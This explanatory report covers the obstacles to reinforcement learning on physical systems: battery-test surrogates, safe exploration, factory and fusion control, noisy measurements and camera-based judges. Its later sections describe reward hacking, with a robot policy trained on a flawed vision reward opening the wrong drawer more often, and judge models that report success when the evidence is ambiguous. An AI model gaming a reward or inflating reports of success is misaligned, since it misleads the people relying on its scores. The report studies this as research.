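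Software developers can partly work around long attempts with in-flight weight updates, which Kourabi and Patel describe. The trainer replaces the model's weights during an attempt, which then continues under the new weights but keeps some stored calculations from the old ones. This can double the number of updates in the same time. The method works because a language model keeps making choices until the attempt ends. A battery on test follows the schedule that the policy chose at the start, so new weights can't affect the rest of the test. A laboratory can give idle processors other work, so the lost months matter more than the lost computing time.

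The other option is to get a result sooner. Kourabi and Patel suggest splitting a long experiment into stages and rewarding each one separately. Researchers can also use a surrogate, a quick or cheap measurement that predicts a slow or expensive one.

### Finding a fast-charging protocol in 16 days

In the best-known example, *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning* (2020), Attia, Grover and colleagues looked for a way to charge a small commercial lithium-ion cell from empty to 80% in ten minutes without wearing it out quickly. The manufacturer had designed the cell to charge in 17 minutes. The team measured its cycle life, the number of times it can charge and discharge before its capacity falls to 80% of the nominal value.

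Each candidate protocol divided the charge into four equal parts, with a constant current for each. The team could choose the first three currents, and the ten-minute limit fixed the fourth. Limits on the size of each current left 224 protocols. Testing one battery until it wore out took about 40 days, and the testing machine could test 48 batteries at once. Batteries vary, so a thorough study would test each protocol three times. That would require 672 batteries, or 14 full loads of the machine, and take about 560 days.

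The surrogate predicted cycle life from the first 100 cycles, which took about four days. The team used a linear formula with five inputs rather than extending the capacity curve, which works poorly because capacity falls slowly for most of a battery's life and then drops sharply near the end. Three of the inputs describe how the battery's discharge curve changes between the 10th and the 100th cycle, which reveals wear before capacity has fallen much. The team fitted the formula to 41 batteries that earlier work had tested to failure. On other batteries from that work, its typical error was 122 cycles, or about 13%.

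An optimiser then chose which protocols to test. It kept an estimate of the cycle life of each protocol, μ, and of how uncertain that estimate was, σ. After a random first round, it picked the 48 protocols with the highest values of

*μ + βσ*

A protocol could score well because its estimated performance was high or because little was known about it. The weight on uncertainty, β, halved with each round, so the search moved from exploring uncertain protocols to confirming promising ones. Each result also changed the estimates for protocols with similar currents. As a result, the optimiser could skip 117 of the 224 protocols and use two-thirds of the batteries on the most promising fifth.

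The four rounds took four days each, or 16 days in total instead of 560, which is 35 times as fast. Each test took a tenth of the time, and the study used 192 batteries instead of 672, a 3.5-fold reduction. Most of the speed-up therefore came from the surrogate's early predictions. In a later comparison, picking protocols at random did about as well as the optimiser when both used the early predictions and the testing budget was small. The 560-day figure also assumes testing protocols more than once. Testing each one once would have taken five loads of the machine, or 200 days. The 16 days leave out the 41 batteries used to develop the prediction formula, which would have occupied the same machine for perhaps another 40 days.

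The optimiser was Bayesian and did not use reinforcement learning. It solved a type of bandit problem, in which each trial is a single choice and the aim is to find the best option. The study produced a charging schedule and a map of how long batteries should last under each schedule. It was an experiment loop rather than a training loop, because no policy learned to respond to a battery's condition. A training loop would benefit from the same surrogate, but at four days a round it would still need about seven years to match R1-Zero's 650 rounds.

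### What the surrogate got wrong

To check the results, Attia and colleagues tested nine protocols on five batteries each until the batteries failed. Batteries using the optimiser's three top-ranked protocols lasted 895 cycles on average, compared with 728 for those using four protocols based on earlier publications. The optimiser had correctly ordered 33 of the 36 pairs among the nine protocols.

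The study's supplement lists the optimiser's estimated battery life for every protocol, and the estimates for the top protocols were well above the measured lives. The three highest-ranked protocols had estimates of 1,174 to 1,185 cycles but lasted 884 to 912. The protocol ranked 154th had an estimate of 876 and lasted 870. The top-ranked protocol therefore outlasted it by 20 cycles instead of the predicted 309, and chance variation between batteries could easily explain a 20-cycle gap. Another protocol, ranked 38th, had an estimate of 1,103 and lasted 755. The search reliably separated good protocols from bad ones, but it could not identify the best of the good ones.

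Attia and colleagues attribute most of the error to storage. The batteries in the final check had been stored nearly 20 months longer than the earliest ones used to build the formula, and the formula overestimated their lives by 145 cycles on average. An equal error on every battery would not change the ranking. But a search that picks the highest of many uncertain estimates will tend to pick those that are too high by chance, which may be part of why its top picks fell so far short of their estimates.

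A surrogate can fail more seriously when the damage starts late. Suppose a charging protocol caused a fault after 500 cycles but showed no sign of it in the first 100. The formula would score the protocol highly, and the optimiser would assign it more batteries, much as a policy learns to exploit a weak unit test. The formula had also been fitted to 41 batteries charged on simpler schedules than those in the search, so it was extrapolating somewhat. Only the full-length check could rule out such a failure, and it took 40 days, longer than the search.

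### Later battery results

Researchers have since tried to avoid the work of building the surrogate. *Feature-driven closed-loop optimization for battery fast charging* (2023) searched 224 ten-minute protocols by optimising an early sign of wear directly, without a formula for predicting cycle life. This avoids testing a first group of batteries to failure, but makes the search depend on that one sign.

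In *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) predicted the cycle life of 123 large battery cells of the kind used in electric cars, covering eight designs. Their model was trained only on public data from small cylindrical cells. The method combined data from the first 50 cycles of 63 of the large cells with a physics simulation of what was happening inside them, and predicted how long those cells would last. It then used those predictions to estimate the lives of the other 60, which it treated as not yet built. The average error across 37 groups of similar cells was 7.2%.

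The team calculates that this would cut testing from 1,333 days to 33. A full test of 1,000 cycles at two hours each takes 83 days, and a machine that holds eight cells would need 16 loads to test all 123 cells. The shorter test of 50 cycles takes about four days, and its 63 cells need eight loads. Most of the saving again comes from the shorter test, which is 20 times as fast, while testing fewer cells only halves the number of loads. With different assumptions, the team calculates a cut from 420 days to 14. A company with enough channels to test all 123 cells at once would need 83 days for the full test and about four for the shorter one.

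These times are calculated, because the cells had already been fully tested during five years of development at the battery maker Farasis. Farasis also funded the study, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *AI tool predicts battery cycle life with just a few days' data* (2026). The method predicts how long a given design will last but doesn't choose a better one. Its predictions are also less accurate for cells for which it has no test data, with a typical error of 142 cycles for those groups, compared with 56 for groups with 50 cycles of data.

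## Which physical experiments are too dangerous or too hard to repeat?

When a battery wears out early on a test bench, the laboratory loses only that battery, but other trials can break the machine that runs them or leave it unable to start the next one. Reinforcement learning runs into both problems because it depends on exploration, in which the policy tries actions with unknown results, and some of them will turn out badly.

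In software, the worst result of a failed experiment is usually a discarded container. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that on live equipment, exploratory actions almost always have consequences, and the policy has no separate environment to train in. Operators therefore limit exploration, so the data cover only a small part of the conditions the policy may later face.

### Safe at the end, or safe throughout

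Researchers usually state the problem by giving each step a cost as well as a reward. The cost might be 1 when a robot hits something and 0 otherwise. The aim is then to

*maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d*

Here π is the policy, J_r its expected total reward in a trial, J_c its expected total cost, and d the limit on that cost. Because the limit is separate from the reward, a policy can't make up for collisions by working faster.

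Many algorithms solve this by charging the policy a price for each unit of cost. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when it is well within it. The algorithm therefore finds the right price partly by breaking the limit, and only the finished policy can be expected to respect it. *Safe exploration* requires more. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, write the condition as

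*J_c(π_n) ≤ d for every n from 1 to N*

where π_n is the policy used in trial n and N is the number of trials.

Suppose a robot may collide in at most 1% of trials, and training lowers its collision rate steadily from 40% to 1% over 1,000 trials. The finished policy meets the limit, but the robot has collided about 205 times during training. If the limit also applied throughout training, the robot would collide about ten times at most. Even that is too many if one collision destroys the robot, because a limit on the expected number of collisions still allows occasional ones.

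Stopping a trial at the last moment can be too late to prevent an accident. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour towards a wall two metres away hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) therefore requires every policy used during learning to be safe indefinitely, including after the trial ends. The learning algorithm has to identify the states from which it can still stay safe before it has collected much data about the environment.

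### Limits and filters

The simplest protection is a hard limit on what the policy can command. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a learned heating controller in an occupied house, where a fixed rule blocked every thermostat setting below 17°C. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses simple geometric rules to keep a robot safe during training. Such limits need no model of the system and are easy to check. But they work only if engineers can describe the danger in terms of the command, and too tight a limit may rule out the best solution.

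According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a commercial cooling controller can guarantee by construction that its own actions stay within limits, but it can only predict whether future sensor readings will. For example, it can enforce a minimum chiller setting but can't guarantee the temperature in a meeting room an hour later.

Keeping the whole system within limits requires a model of how it responds. A safety filter uses such a model to check each action and replaces an unsafe one with a nearby safe one. Many filters rely on a control barrier function, h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

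*rate of change of h ≥ −α × h*

For a robot near a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. If α is 2 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second from a metre away, but only up to 20 centimetres per second from 10 centimetres away. It slows as it gets closer and never reaches the wall, as long as it can change speed as quickly as the model assumes.

Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how a safety filter affects learning in a simulated drone and simulated robot arms playing air hockey, with 15 runs per experiment. Their earlier filter slowed learning, especially at the start, because it weakened movements away from a limit as well as movements towards it. An arm near the edge of its workspace therefore had trouble getting back. When they changed the filter to act only on movements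 towards a limit, the policies learned faster and generally performed better in the end. The faster arms sometimes broke the limits slightly, because the filter's model left out the motors' torque and the low-level controller.

In two of the set-ups, an algorithm without a filter scored higher by continuing to break the limits, but on the full-size arm it couldn't learn the task at all. A filter restricts the policy, but it also contains information about which movements are worth trying.

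Safety filters can also make a stable system cycle endlessly or settle at new resting points, as Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*. For example, a robot heading straight for a target behind a pillar may stop in front of the pillar because the filter cancels every command to move forward. In numerical experiments on systems with simple linear dynamics, the researchers removed some of these resting points by tuning the controller and filter together.

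A policy may also come to depend on its safety filter. In simulated navigation tests, *CBF-RL* (2025) found that a policy trained only with a filter did well while the filter was running and much worse without it. When a filter corrects unsafe actions without penalising them, the policy learns little about avoiding them. Policies trained with both a filter and a reward for safe behaviour could reach the goal without the filter.

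### Someone or something to take over

Human takeover needs no model, and a person can react to dangers that nobody thought to write down. But the person must be watching and quick enough to respond. Constant supervision also prevents savings on labour, the largest part of a robot trial's cost. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, warn that reducing interventions can lower the cost but also undermine safety if the robot needed the help. Some systems change too quickly for a person to take over. For example, certain instabilities in a fusion plasma develop within milliseconds, according to *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025).

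An existing controller can take over much faster. SOOPER, a method proposed by Wendl and colleagues, keeps a cautious controller that already works as a backup while a new policy learns. Before each action, the software adds the cost so far in the trial to a pessimistic prediction of the remaining cost if the new policy acts once more and the old controller then finishes the trial. If the total reaches the limit d, the old controller acts instead. The prediction is higher where the learned model of the system is uncertain, so the new policy can do little in unfamiliar states before the old controller takes over.

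The new policy practices riskier actions in the learned model. A simulated trial ends whenever the old controller would have stepped in, and the policy is credited with only the old controller's expected reward from that point. It therefore learns to avoid situations that need a rescue when it can safely earn more.

The team tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a point behind three tyres, making 60 decisions a second. The car started with a controller trained in simulation. Over five repeated experiments, it roughly doubled its reward and stayed within the safety limit throughout training. This is good evidence that safe learning on real hardware is possible, though the test covered only one short task on a small system.

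The proof behind it assumes that the starting controller is safe on the real system, that the dynamics are smooth within known bounds, and that the model's estimates of its own uncertainty are reliable. It bounds expected total cost with high probability, but doesn't rule out particular events such as touching a tyre. The safety requirement can also slow learning, because the best policy may at first lie outside the set that the learner can show to be safe, and the learner then has to use trials to gather data that widens the set.

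Other recent methods rest on similar assumptions. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) enforces the limit under several plausible models of the system at once, and was tested on real robots. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds safety violations throughout training if the first policy is safe. Its humanoid robot and drone ran policies already trained in simulation, so those tests show that the policies transferred, but not whether the robots could have learned safely in the real world.

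### Putting the scene back

SOOPER's proof also assumes that each trial ends with a reset. Software resets by copying a stored state. A physical scene has to be rebuilt, usually by a person, who adds to the cost of every trial, or by a fixture, such as the bins into which Google's robots dropped the objects they had grasped. Fixtures are cheap to run, but each suits only one kind of task. Coding agents have begun to build automatic resets, which may make setup less tedious.

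A third option is to train a second policy to disturb the scene. *The ingredients of real world robotic reinforcement learning* (Gupta, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes two problems with letting a robot practise without resets. The robot can get stuck in one state for a long time, and if it does complete the task, it does best by staying at the goal, so it never practises from anywhere else. The paper's solution is to alternate between the policy learning the task and a second policy that moves the scene into states the robot has rarely visited.

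With this method, a three-fingered hand learned to sort beads and turn a valve while running unattended overnight. The team acknowledges that the tasks were fairly simple and the workspace small. The second policy also takes robot time that could have gone to the task. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* describes a more recent approach, which replays a successful part of a recorded demonstration when the robot stops making progress.

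None of these methods can reverse a spill or the curing of glue. They also don't restore the scene as exactly as copying files restores a software environment. If a plug lies a few millimetres further away on one robot trial than on the next, part of the difference in reward comes from the starting position.

### Worn parts and used-up specimens

Putting the objects back in place does not undo wear on the machine. Rubber pads lose grip, joints loosen and sensors drift, so the environment changes while the policy learns. This weakens off-policy learning, because an old record of a gripper closing on a cup may no longer show what the same action would do once the pads have worn smooth. The trainer then has to discard old data or give the policy enough information to detect the change. These changes can also be mistaken for learning or hide it. Engineers can check for them by rerunning a fixed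 reference policy from time to time, but this uses up more trials.

Exploration can speed up wear, because abrupt changes in commands strain motors and switches. The household heating study suggests penalising rapid changes in control to make equipment last longer. Like a filter, this penalty narrows the range of behaviour to learn from.

Some tests destroy the specimen by design. A tensile test pulls a piece of metal until it breaks, and a crash test wrecks a car. Each trial needs a new specimen, which adds the time and cost of making one. Because engineers cannot test the same specimen again under a different treatment, they have to test several specimens of each option, as the battery researchers did in their final check. This is affordable with small commercial cells but much less so with prototype engines.

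### Learning to run a factory's heating

Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, analyse a case that involves most of these difficulties, the high-temperature heating network of the ETA Research Factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Two combined heat and power units burn gas to produce heat and electricity, a boiler produces heat alone, and a storage tank lets the factory make heat when electricity prices are favourable and use it later. The controller is meant to keep costs low while supplying water at 70°C for production, or 55°C when only the building needs heat.

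The team surrounded the policy with protections:

- If the temperature in the middle of a second, buffer tank left its permitted range (45 to 85°C during production), the factory's existing rule-based controller took over until it recovered.
- The policy chose only among a few preset modes for each machine, and the existing low-level controls continued to run the pumps and valves.
- Once a heat and power unit had started, the policy had to leave it running for at least three hours, because frequent starts wear it out.

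The policy learned entirely in simulation, using PPO. Each training trial covered seven days, with a decision every three minutes, or 3,360 decisions. The real factory could have completed only 52 such trials a year. The team calibrated the simulator with measurements from the factory, and in a two-day check its totals were within 6% of the measured values for electricity and 5% for gas. But several calibrated values ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, which suggests that the simulator left something out or that some measurements were wrong.

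The table compares the learned policy with the existing rules over 90 simulated days and three days on the real network.

| Measure | Simulation: rules | Simulation: learned | Real: rules | Real: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
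| Average run of heat and power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

In simulation, the policy cut costs by 18%. On the real network, costs were about 4% higher than under the rules it was meant to improve on, and the temperature shortfall was three times as large. The system ran stably, so the protections worked.

Some of the problems had already appeared in simulation. The policy kept switching the storage tank between charging and discharging and never used the second heat and power unit. This steadied the temperature but didn't exploit changes in electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues suggest that the policy lacked forecasts, that the reward gave too little weight to long-term costs, and that the discount factor undervalued later savings. Restricting the policy to preset modes made the plant more stable but limited how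 much the policy could gain.

Three days is a short test, and resets were a problem here too. In simulation both controllers started from the same state, but on the real network each test began with whatever heat the tanks held. The different starting conditions could account for the small cost difference of 0.3 cents, but the larger temperature shortfall is harder to explain that way. The team thinks learning on the real network is feasible but would need safe exploration and much better sample efficiency. Any policy trained in a simulator would also need updating as machines age, components change or the factory gets a new electricity tariff.

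Cooling systems have given better results. The economics survey reports live experiments at two sites, run with the equipment company Trane Technologies, in which reinforcement learning cut energy use by 13% at a mixed-use building and 9% at a university's chiller plant. The controller worked at a supervisory level, as in Darmstadt. These were experiments, not a lasting roll-out. The survey doesn't count Google's data-centre cooling project as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source shows that the controller used it. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) still lists the lack of hard safety guarantees as an obstacle to wider use.

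### Controlling a fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a very hot plasma away from its walls. The plasma can become unstable far faster than a person can respond, and losing control of it can damage the machine. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center did all the exploration in simulation. They ran about 5,000 copies of a simulator in parallel, usually for one to three days. A simulated trial ended with a large penalty if the policy broke an operating limit, such as the maximum current in a magnet coil.

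The team varied the plasma's properties during training and imitated the sensors' noise and delays. Before running the policy on TCV, the real tokamak in Lausanne, they removed the random variation it had used to explore, so that it always took the action it estimated to be best. A conventional controller formed the plasma and held it until a preset moment, when the policy took over all 19 coils. The policy worked without further training. In the first demonstration, the plasma's boundary was typically within 0.75 centimetres of the target, and the team's goal was 2 centimetres.

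The difference from Darmstadt probably comes more from the task than from the algorithm. The plasma policy had to control about a second of operation from a known starting state, and physicists have good equations for the magnetic forces involved. The heating policy had to plan over days without forecasts, in a system whose manufacturers often don't publish their control logic. It also had to beat a controller that already worked well, whereas Degrave and colleagues judged the plasma policy mainly by how closely it followed its targets.

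Other fusion laboratories have since followed. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that a policy trained in simulation reached its targets on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, from the first discharge. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026), Sorokin, Stokolesov and Granovskiy randomly hid 30% of a policy's magnetic sensors during training so that it could work with failed sensors, then ran it on the same machine. DIII-D's newer control framework doesn't run a learned model if essential sensor data fail a check, and lower-level software can reject a request for too much heating power.

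If a machine hasn't run yet, trial and error is possible only in simulation. In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) trained a policy for a tokamak the size of ITER, the large international reactor project, with up to 4,000 simulated trials of 200 seconds each. They then tested it, without retraining, with different models of how heat moves through the plasma, and report that control remained robust. This is a useful check, but these tests were also simulated.

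Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, used a simulator to find out which start-up plans a policy could carry out on EAST, a Chinese tokamak. In 148 of 1,024 simulated start-ups, the plasma never reached the intended magnetic configuration. Most failures were at high plasma currents, where the team believes some targets were physically out of reach. On the real machine, each failure would have used up a discharge and might have damaged the wall.

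## How much does one physical measurement tell the learner?

Even when a trial damages nothing and resets cleanly, a person or an instrument still has to measure the result. A unit test does this almost perfectly, because it only has to compare a program's output with a value a programmer wrote down. There is no such exact comparison for a robot that has pushed a plug into a socket. A camera shows the plug's casing but not its contacts, a force sensor registers a click or a scrape, and both readings vary slightly between equally good attempts.

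### Hidden state

A problem is partially observable when the policy receives only an observation x instead of the true state s of the environment. The two are linked by

*O(x | s) = the probability of observing x when the state is s*

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues think that almost every real system on which people would want to use reinforcement learning is only partly observable. A robot usually can't measure the wear in its own joints, and a heating controller usually can't measure the deposits in the pipes. Sensors also fail without any error signal. In simulated tests, policies performed significantly worse when sensor readings froze at one value or dropped out for a while.

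With a noisy sensor, the policy can only have a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state. Suppose a robot's grasps succeed half the time, and a sensor in the gripper reports "held" in 95% of successful grasps and 10% of failed ones. After one "held" reading, the probability that the robot has the part is 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.05), or about 90%. A second "held" reading raises it to about 99% if the sensor's errors are independent. If the sensor is stuck, the second reading adds no information, and the policy can't distinguish a stuck sensor from a working one that reported "held" twice.

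When measurements reveal only part of the state, the best action may depend on everything the policy has seen and done, so the policy needs a memory. Ryabchenko and Mou (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, note that partially observable problems are in general intractable in both computation and data. Practical systems rely on shortcuts. DeepMind's Atari-playing program took the last four video frames as its input, because a single frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving. Other policies use recurrent networks, which carry a summary of past inputs from step to step. Both methods work only if the hidden quantity affects recent readings, and a hairline crack may not affect them until the part breaks.

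Hidden state can also lead the learning algorithm to discourage correct movements. If a worn pad lets a cup slip, the algorithm makes the movements before the slip less probable, even though they were right. A coding agent also sees only part of its environment, the files it has opened, but it can open any other file without changing it and make the program print any value it needs.

### When success is rare

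A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, the amount in one toss of a fair coin. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* makes this point about software, where a long attempt can use a million tokens and return less than one bit. The amount falls further when one outcome is much more common than the other. For a success rate p it is

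*−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)*

A trial that either succeeds or fails gives an average of one bit of information if the policy's success probability is 0.5, but only 0.011 bits if it is 0.001. A thousand trials at the lower probability therefore give about as much information as 11 fair coin tosses.

The effect on training is severe. The chance that a group of 64 such trials contains at least one success is

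*1 − 0.999⁶⁴ ≈ 6%*

In the other 94% of groups, every trial scores zero, which leaves no differences in score for a method like GRPO to learn from. On average, the trainer would need to run 16 groups, or about 1,000 trials, to get one that contains a success. Those trials would cost a robotics team about $720 at 72 cents each with a full-time attendant, and a biology laboratory about $1 million at $1,000 an experiment. Barber and Denain reported that software developers avoid this problem by choosing tasks with a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%. At 2%, 73% of groups of 64 trials contain a success.

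### When the measurement is noisy

Noise matters most when two options are close. Suppose engineers want to know which of two designs is better, and each measurement varies around the design's true value with standard deviation σ. They accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference that isn't there and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ. With n trials of each design, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). Meeting both conditions requires Δ to be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

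*n ≈ 16σ²/Δ²*

If the noise is twice the difference, each design needs 16 × 4 = 64 trials. If it is ten times the difference, each needs 1,600.

Pass-or-fail scores are noisy. Near a 50% success rate their standard deviation is about 0.5, so distinguishing a policy that succeeds 50% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time takes about 400 trials of each. A 20-point difference takes about 100 trials of each. Running both policies from the same starting positions removes some of the variation between trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calculates that 57 of these matched pairs can distinguish two policies 20 points apart.

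Robot researchers usually run 10 to 60 trials, according to *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026). With ten trials, a measured success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points in either direction, and with 100 trials by about ten, according to *RoboLab* (2026). For *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the Toyota Research Institute ran 50 real trials for each combination of task, policy and test condition. The scorers didn't know which policy was running, and they used an image overlay to put objects back in the same places. Many of the effects were detectable only because the samples were larger than usual, and the institute warns that many robotics papers may be reporting noise.

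A learning algorithm doesn't have to settle each comparison before it updates the policy. It can take many small steps, some of them wrong, because random errors largely cancel over a long run. Random noise therefore increases the number of trials needed but doesn't make learning impossible. More trials won't average away a systematic error, however. If a sensor reads high whenever a part is hot, the policy may learn to heat the parts.

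### When success has to be nearly certain

A policy that works 99.9% of the time would still fail about once in every 1,000 attempts, which is too often for many factory jobs. Showing even that much takes a long test. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ. This drops below 5% at

*n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995*

Engineers need 2,995 trials without a failure to claim 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence, or about 4,740 trials if one fails. Gao and colleagues calculate, using a slightly stricter convention, that a perfect record in 20 trials shows only that the success rate is probably above 83.2%.

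At a minute each, 2,995 trials take 50 hours, which a robot can manage. If each trial means testing a part for 90 days, they require 2,995 parts. The calculation also assumes that trials are independent, but Gao and colleagues point out that robot trials share set-ups and operators. Three thousand insertions with one gripper and one batch of plugs are weak evidence about the next batch. Strictly, the count also starts again whenever training changes the policy.

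If a policy succeeds 99.9% of the time, 94% of groups of 64 attempts contain no failure, so a nearly perfect policy gives the training algorithm as little to learn from as one that almost always fails.

### Rewards for getting closer

When success is rare, researchers usually reward intermediate steps, which they call reward shaping. Suppose a task consists of grasping a part, aligning it and pushing it in, and an untrained policy succeeds at each stage one time in ten. It then completes the whole task about once in 1,000 trials. If the trainer also rewards the grasp, almost every group of 64 trials contains several successes at that stage, so the policy can learn to grasp and then learn the later stages.

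Carelessly chosen bonuses can make the bonus itself the goal. A robot paid for every grasp may learn to pick up the part and drop it repeatedly. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid this by paying only for changes in progress:

*bonus = γ × (progress after the step) − (progress before it)*

Here γ is the discount factor. A robot that drops the part loses the bonus it earned by picking it up, so it gains nothing by repeating the cycle. This requires the measure of progress to fall when the work is undone. Under fairly general conditions, adding the bonus to the true reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but this guarantee doesn't hold without the true reward.

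In a simulator, a program can read both from the positions of the objects. On a real robot, someone has to build a sensor for each task or find a judge that works for many tasks.

### Cameras as judges

The most popular general way to judge an attempt is to give a vision-language model a video of it and a written instruction, and have the model return a score. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 114 methods of this broad kind.

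Models that judge from recordings whether an attempt succeeded work well in favourable conditions. *TOPReward* (2026) computes a score from the probabilities that a general-purpose model assigns to its next words. On 279 attempts from one collection, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 96.5% of the time. Performance drops when the recordings come from many places. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 0.5. The models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but were close to chance when it depended on whether two things were touching. None exceeded 0.60 on precise assembly. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended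 to report success.

Such errors do the most harm when success is rare. Suppose a judge is wrong on 23% of successes and 23% of failures, and the policy succeeds once in 1,000 trials. The judge will pass about 230 failures and probably the one success, so training on its scores would mostly reinforce failure. *SOLE-R1* (2026) describes this outcome with GPT-5 and Gemini models as judges. Many of the failed policies reliably earned high progress scores while their true success rate stayed near zero. *RoboReward* (2026) gives individual examples of errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics. The model gave full marks to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of placed on it, and two out of five to a robot that had opened the drawer as asked.

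Newer models haven't removed the problem. Liang and colleagues tested 27 judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best final scores were good enough to rank whole attempts and filter out bad ones, but the judges were much worse at scoring progress from moment to moment. On whole videos, GPT-6.1 Sol noticed only 24% of the moments when the task moved backwards, though 74% of the setbacks it reported were real. In one video the robot knocked over a shelf it was meant to fill, and two of the nine judges shown ended with a higher score than before. On a common measure of progress scoring, a control that only counted elapsed time beat every judge. If the judge doesn't notice that the robot has dropped a part, the learner keeps the bonus it got for progress.

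Partial observability also affects the judge. When Liang and colleagues used camera angles that showed nothing of the task, most of the judges asked to compare two moments still reported progress. None of the systems tested could answer that the evidence was insufficient.

### Opening the wrong drawer

A flawed reward can make one kind of failure more common even while the success rate rises. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) trained a policy in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a camera-based reward model called Robometer. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which the robot opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. Policies trained on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete raised their success rate by 13.9 points, with almost no increase in wrong-drawer failures. The researchers then tested the policies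 on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row below.

| Training reward | Right drawer opened | Failed by opening the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer had looked accurate beforehand because it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But in most of those failures, little happened. When the failures were attempts that opened the wrong drawer, it scored the success higher only 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

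When a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, the best policy under that penalty follows a simple rule:

*new probability of an outcome ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ λ)*

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a policy opens the right drawer in 17% of trials, opens the wrong one in 14% and fails some other way in 69%, and the reward doubles the weight of both kinds of opening. After rescaling, the shares become 26%, 21% and 53%. Any outcome that scores above the ones it can replace becomes more common, whether or not it is what anyone wanted.

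Luo and colleagues used the rule to predict, before training, which of three arrangements of a block-stacking task the policy would exploit. In the predicted arrangement, the share of trials in which the policy stacked the wrong block rose from 20% to 69%. It didn't rise in the other two. To fix this, they rescored each attempt on images in which the objects not named in the instruction had been put back in place. This is easy in a simulator but much harder with footage of a real room.

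### Paying to look

Some measurements are too disruptive, destructive or risky for the policy to take at every step. A chemist may have to stop a reaction to draw a sample, and a full inspection of a battery requires cutting it open. Ryabchenko and Mou give the example of clinical treatment, where an invasive test shows more about the patient's condition but carries risks.

In this model, each action a has a probability β(a) of revealing the state. As with control delay, the policy can use only the last observed state and the actions taken since then, but here those actions determine how long it goes without an observation. It receives only the total reward for the interval between observations.

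Suppose continuing with a spoiled batch wastes $400, and a reliable test costs $50. Testing is worthwhile when the probability that the batch has spoiled is above 50 ÷ 400, or 12.5%. Below that, it is better to continue without testing. The policy therefore needs an accurate estimate of that probability even when it hasn't tested the batch, and it can learn how batches spoil only by paying for tests.

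Ryabchenko and Mou prove that when the environment has a simple linear structure, a learner with triggered observations can have losses that grow no faster with the number of trials than those of a learner that always sees the state. The triggered learner's losses are measured against the best policy with the same limits on observation, which may do much worse than one that sees everything. Their experiments were all simulated.

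### Papers without failures

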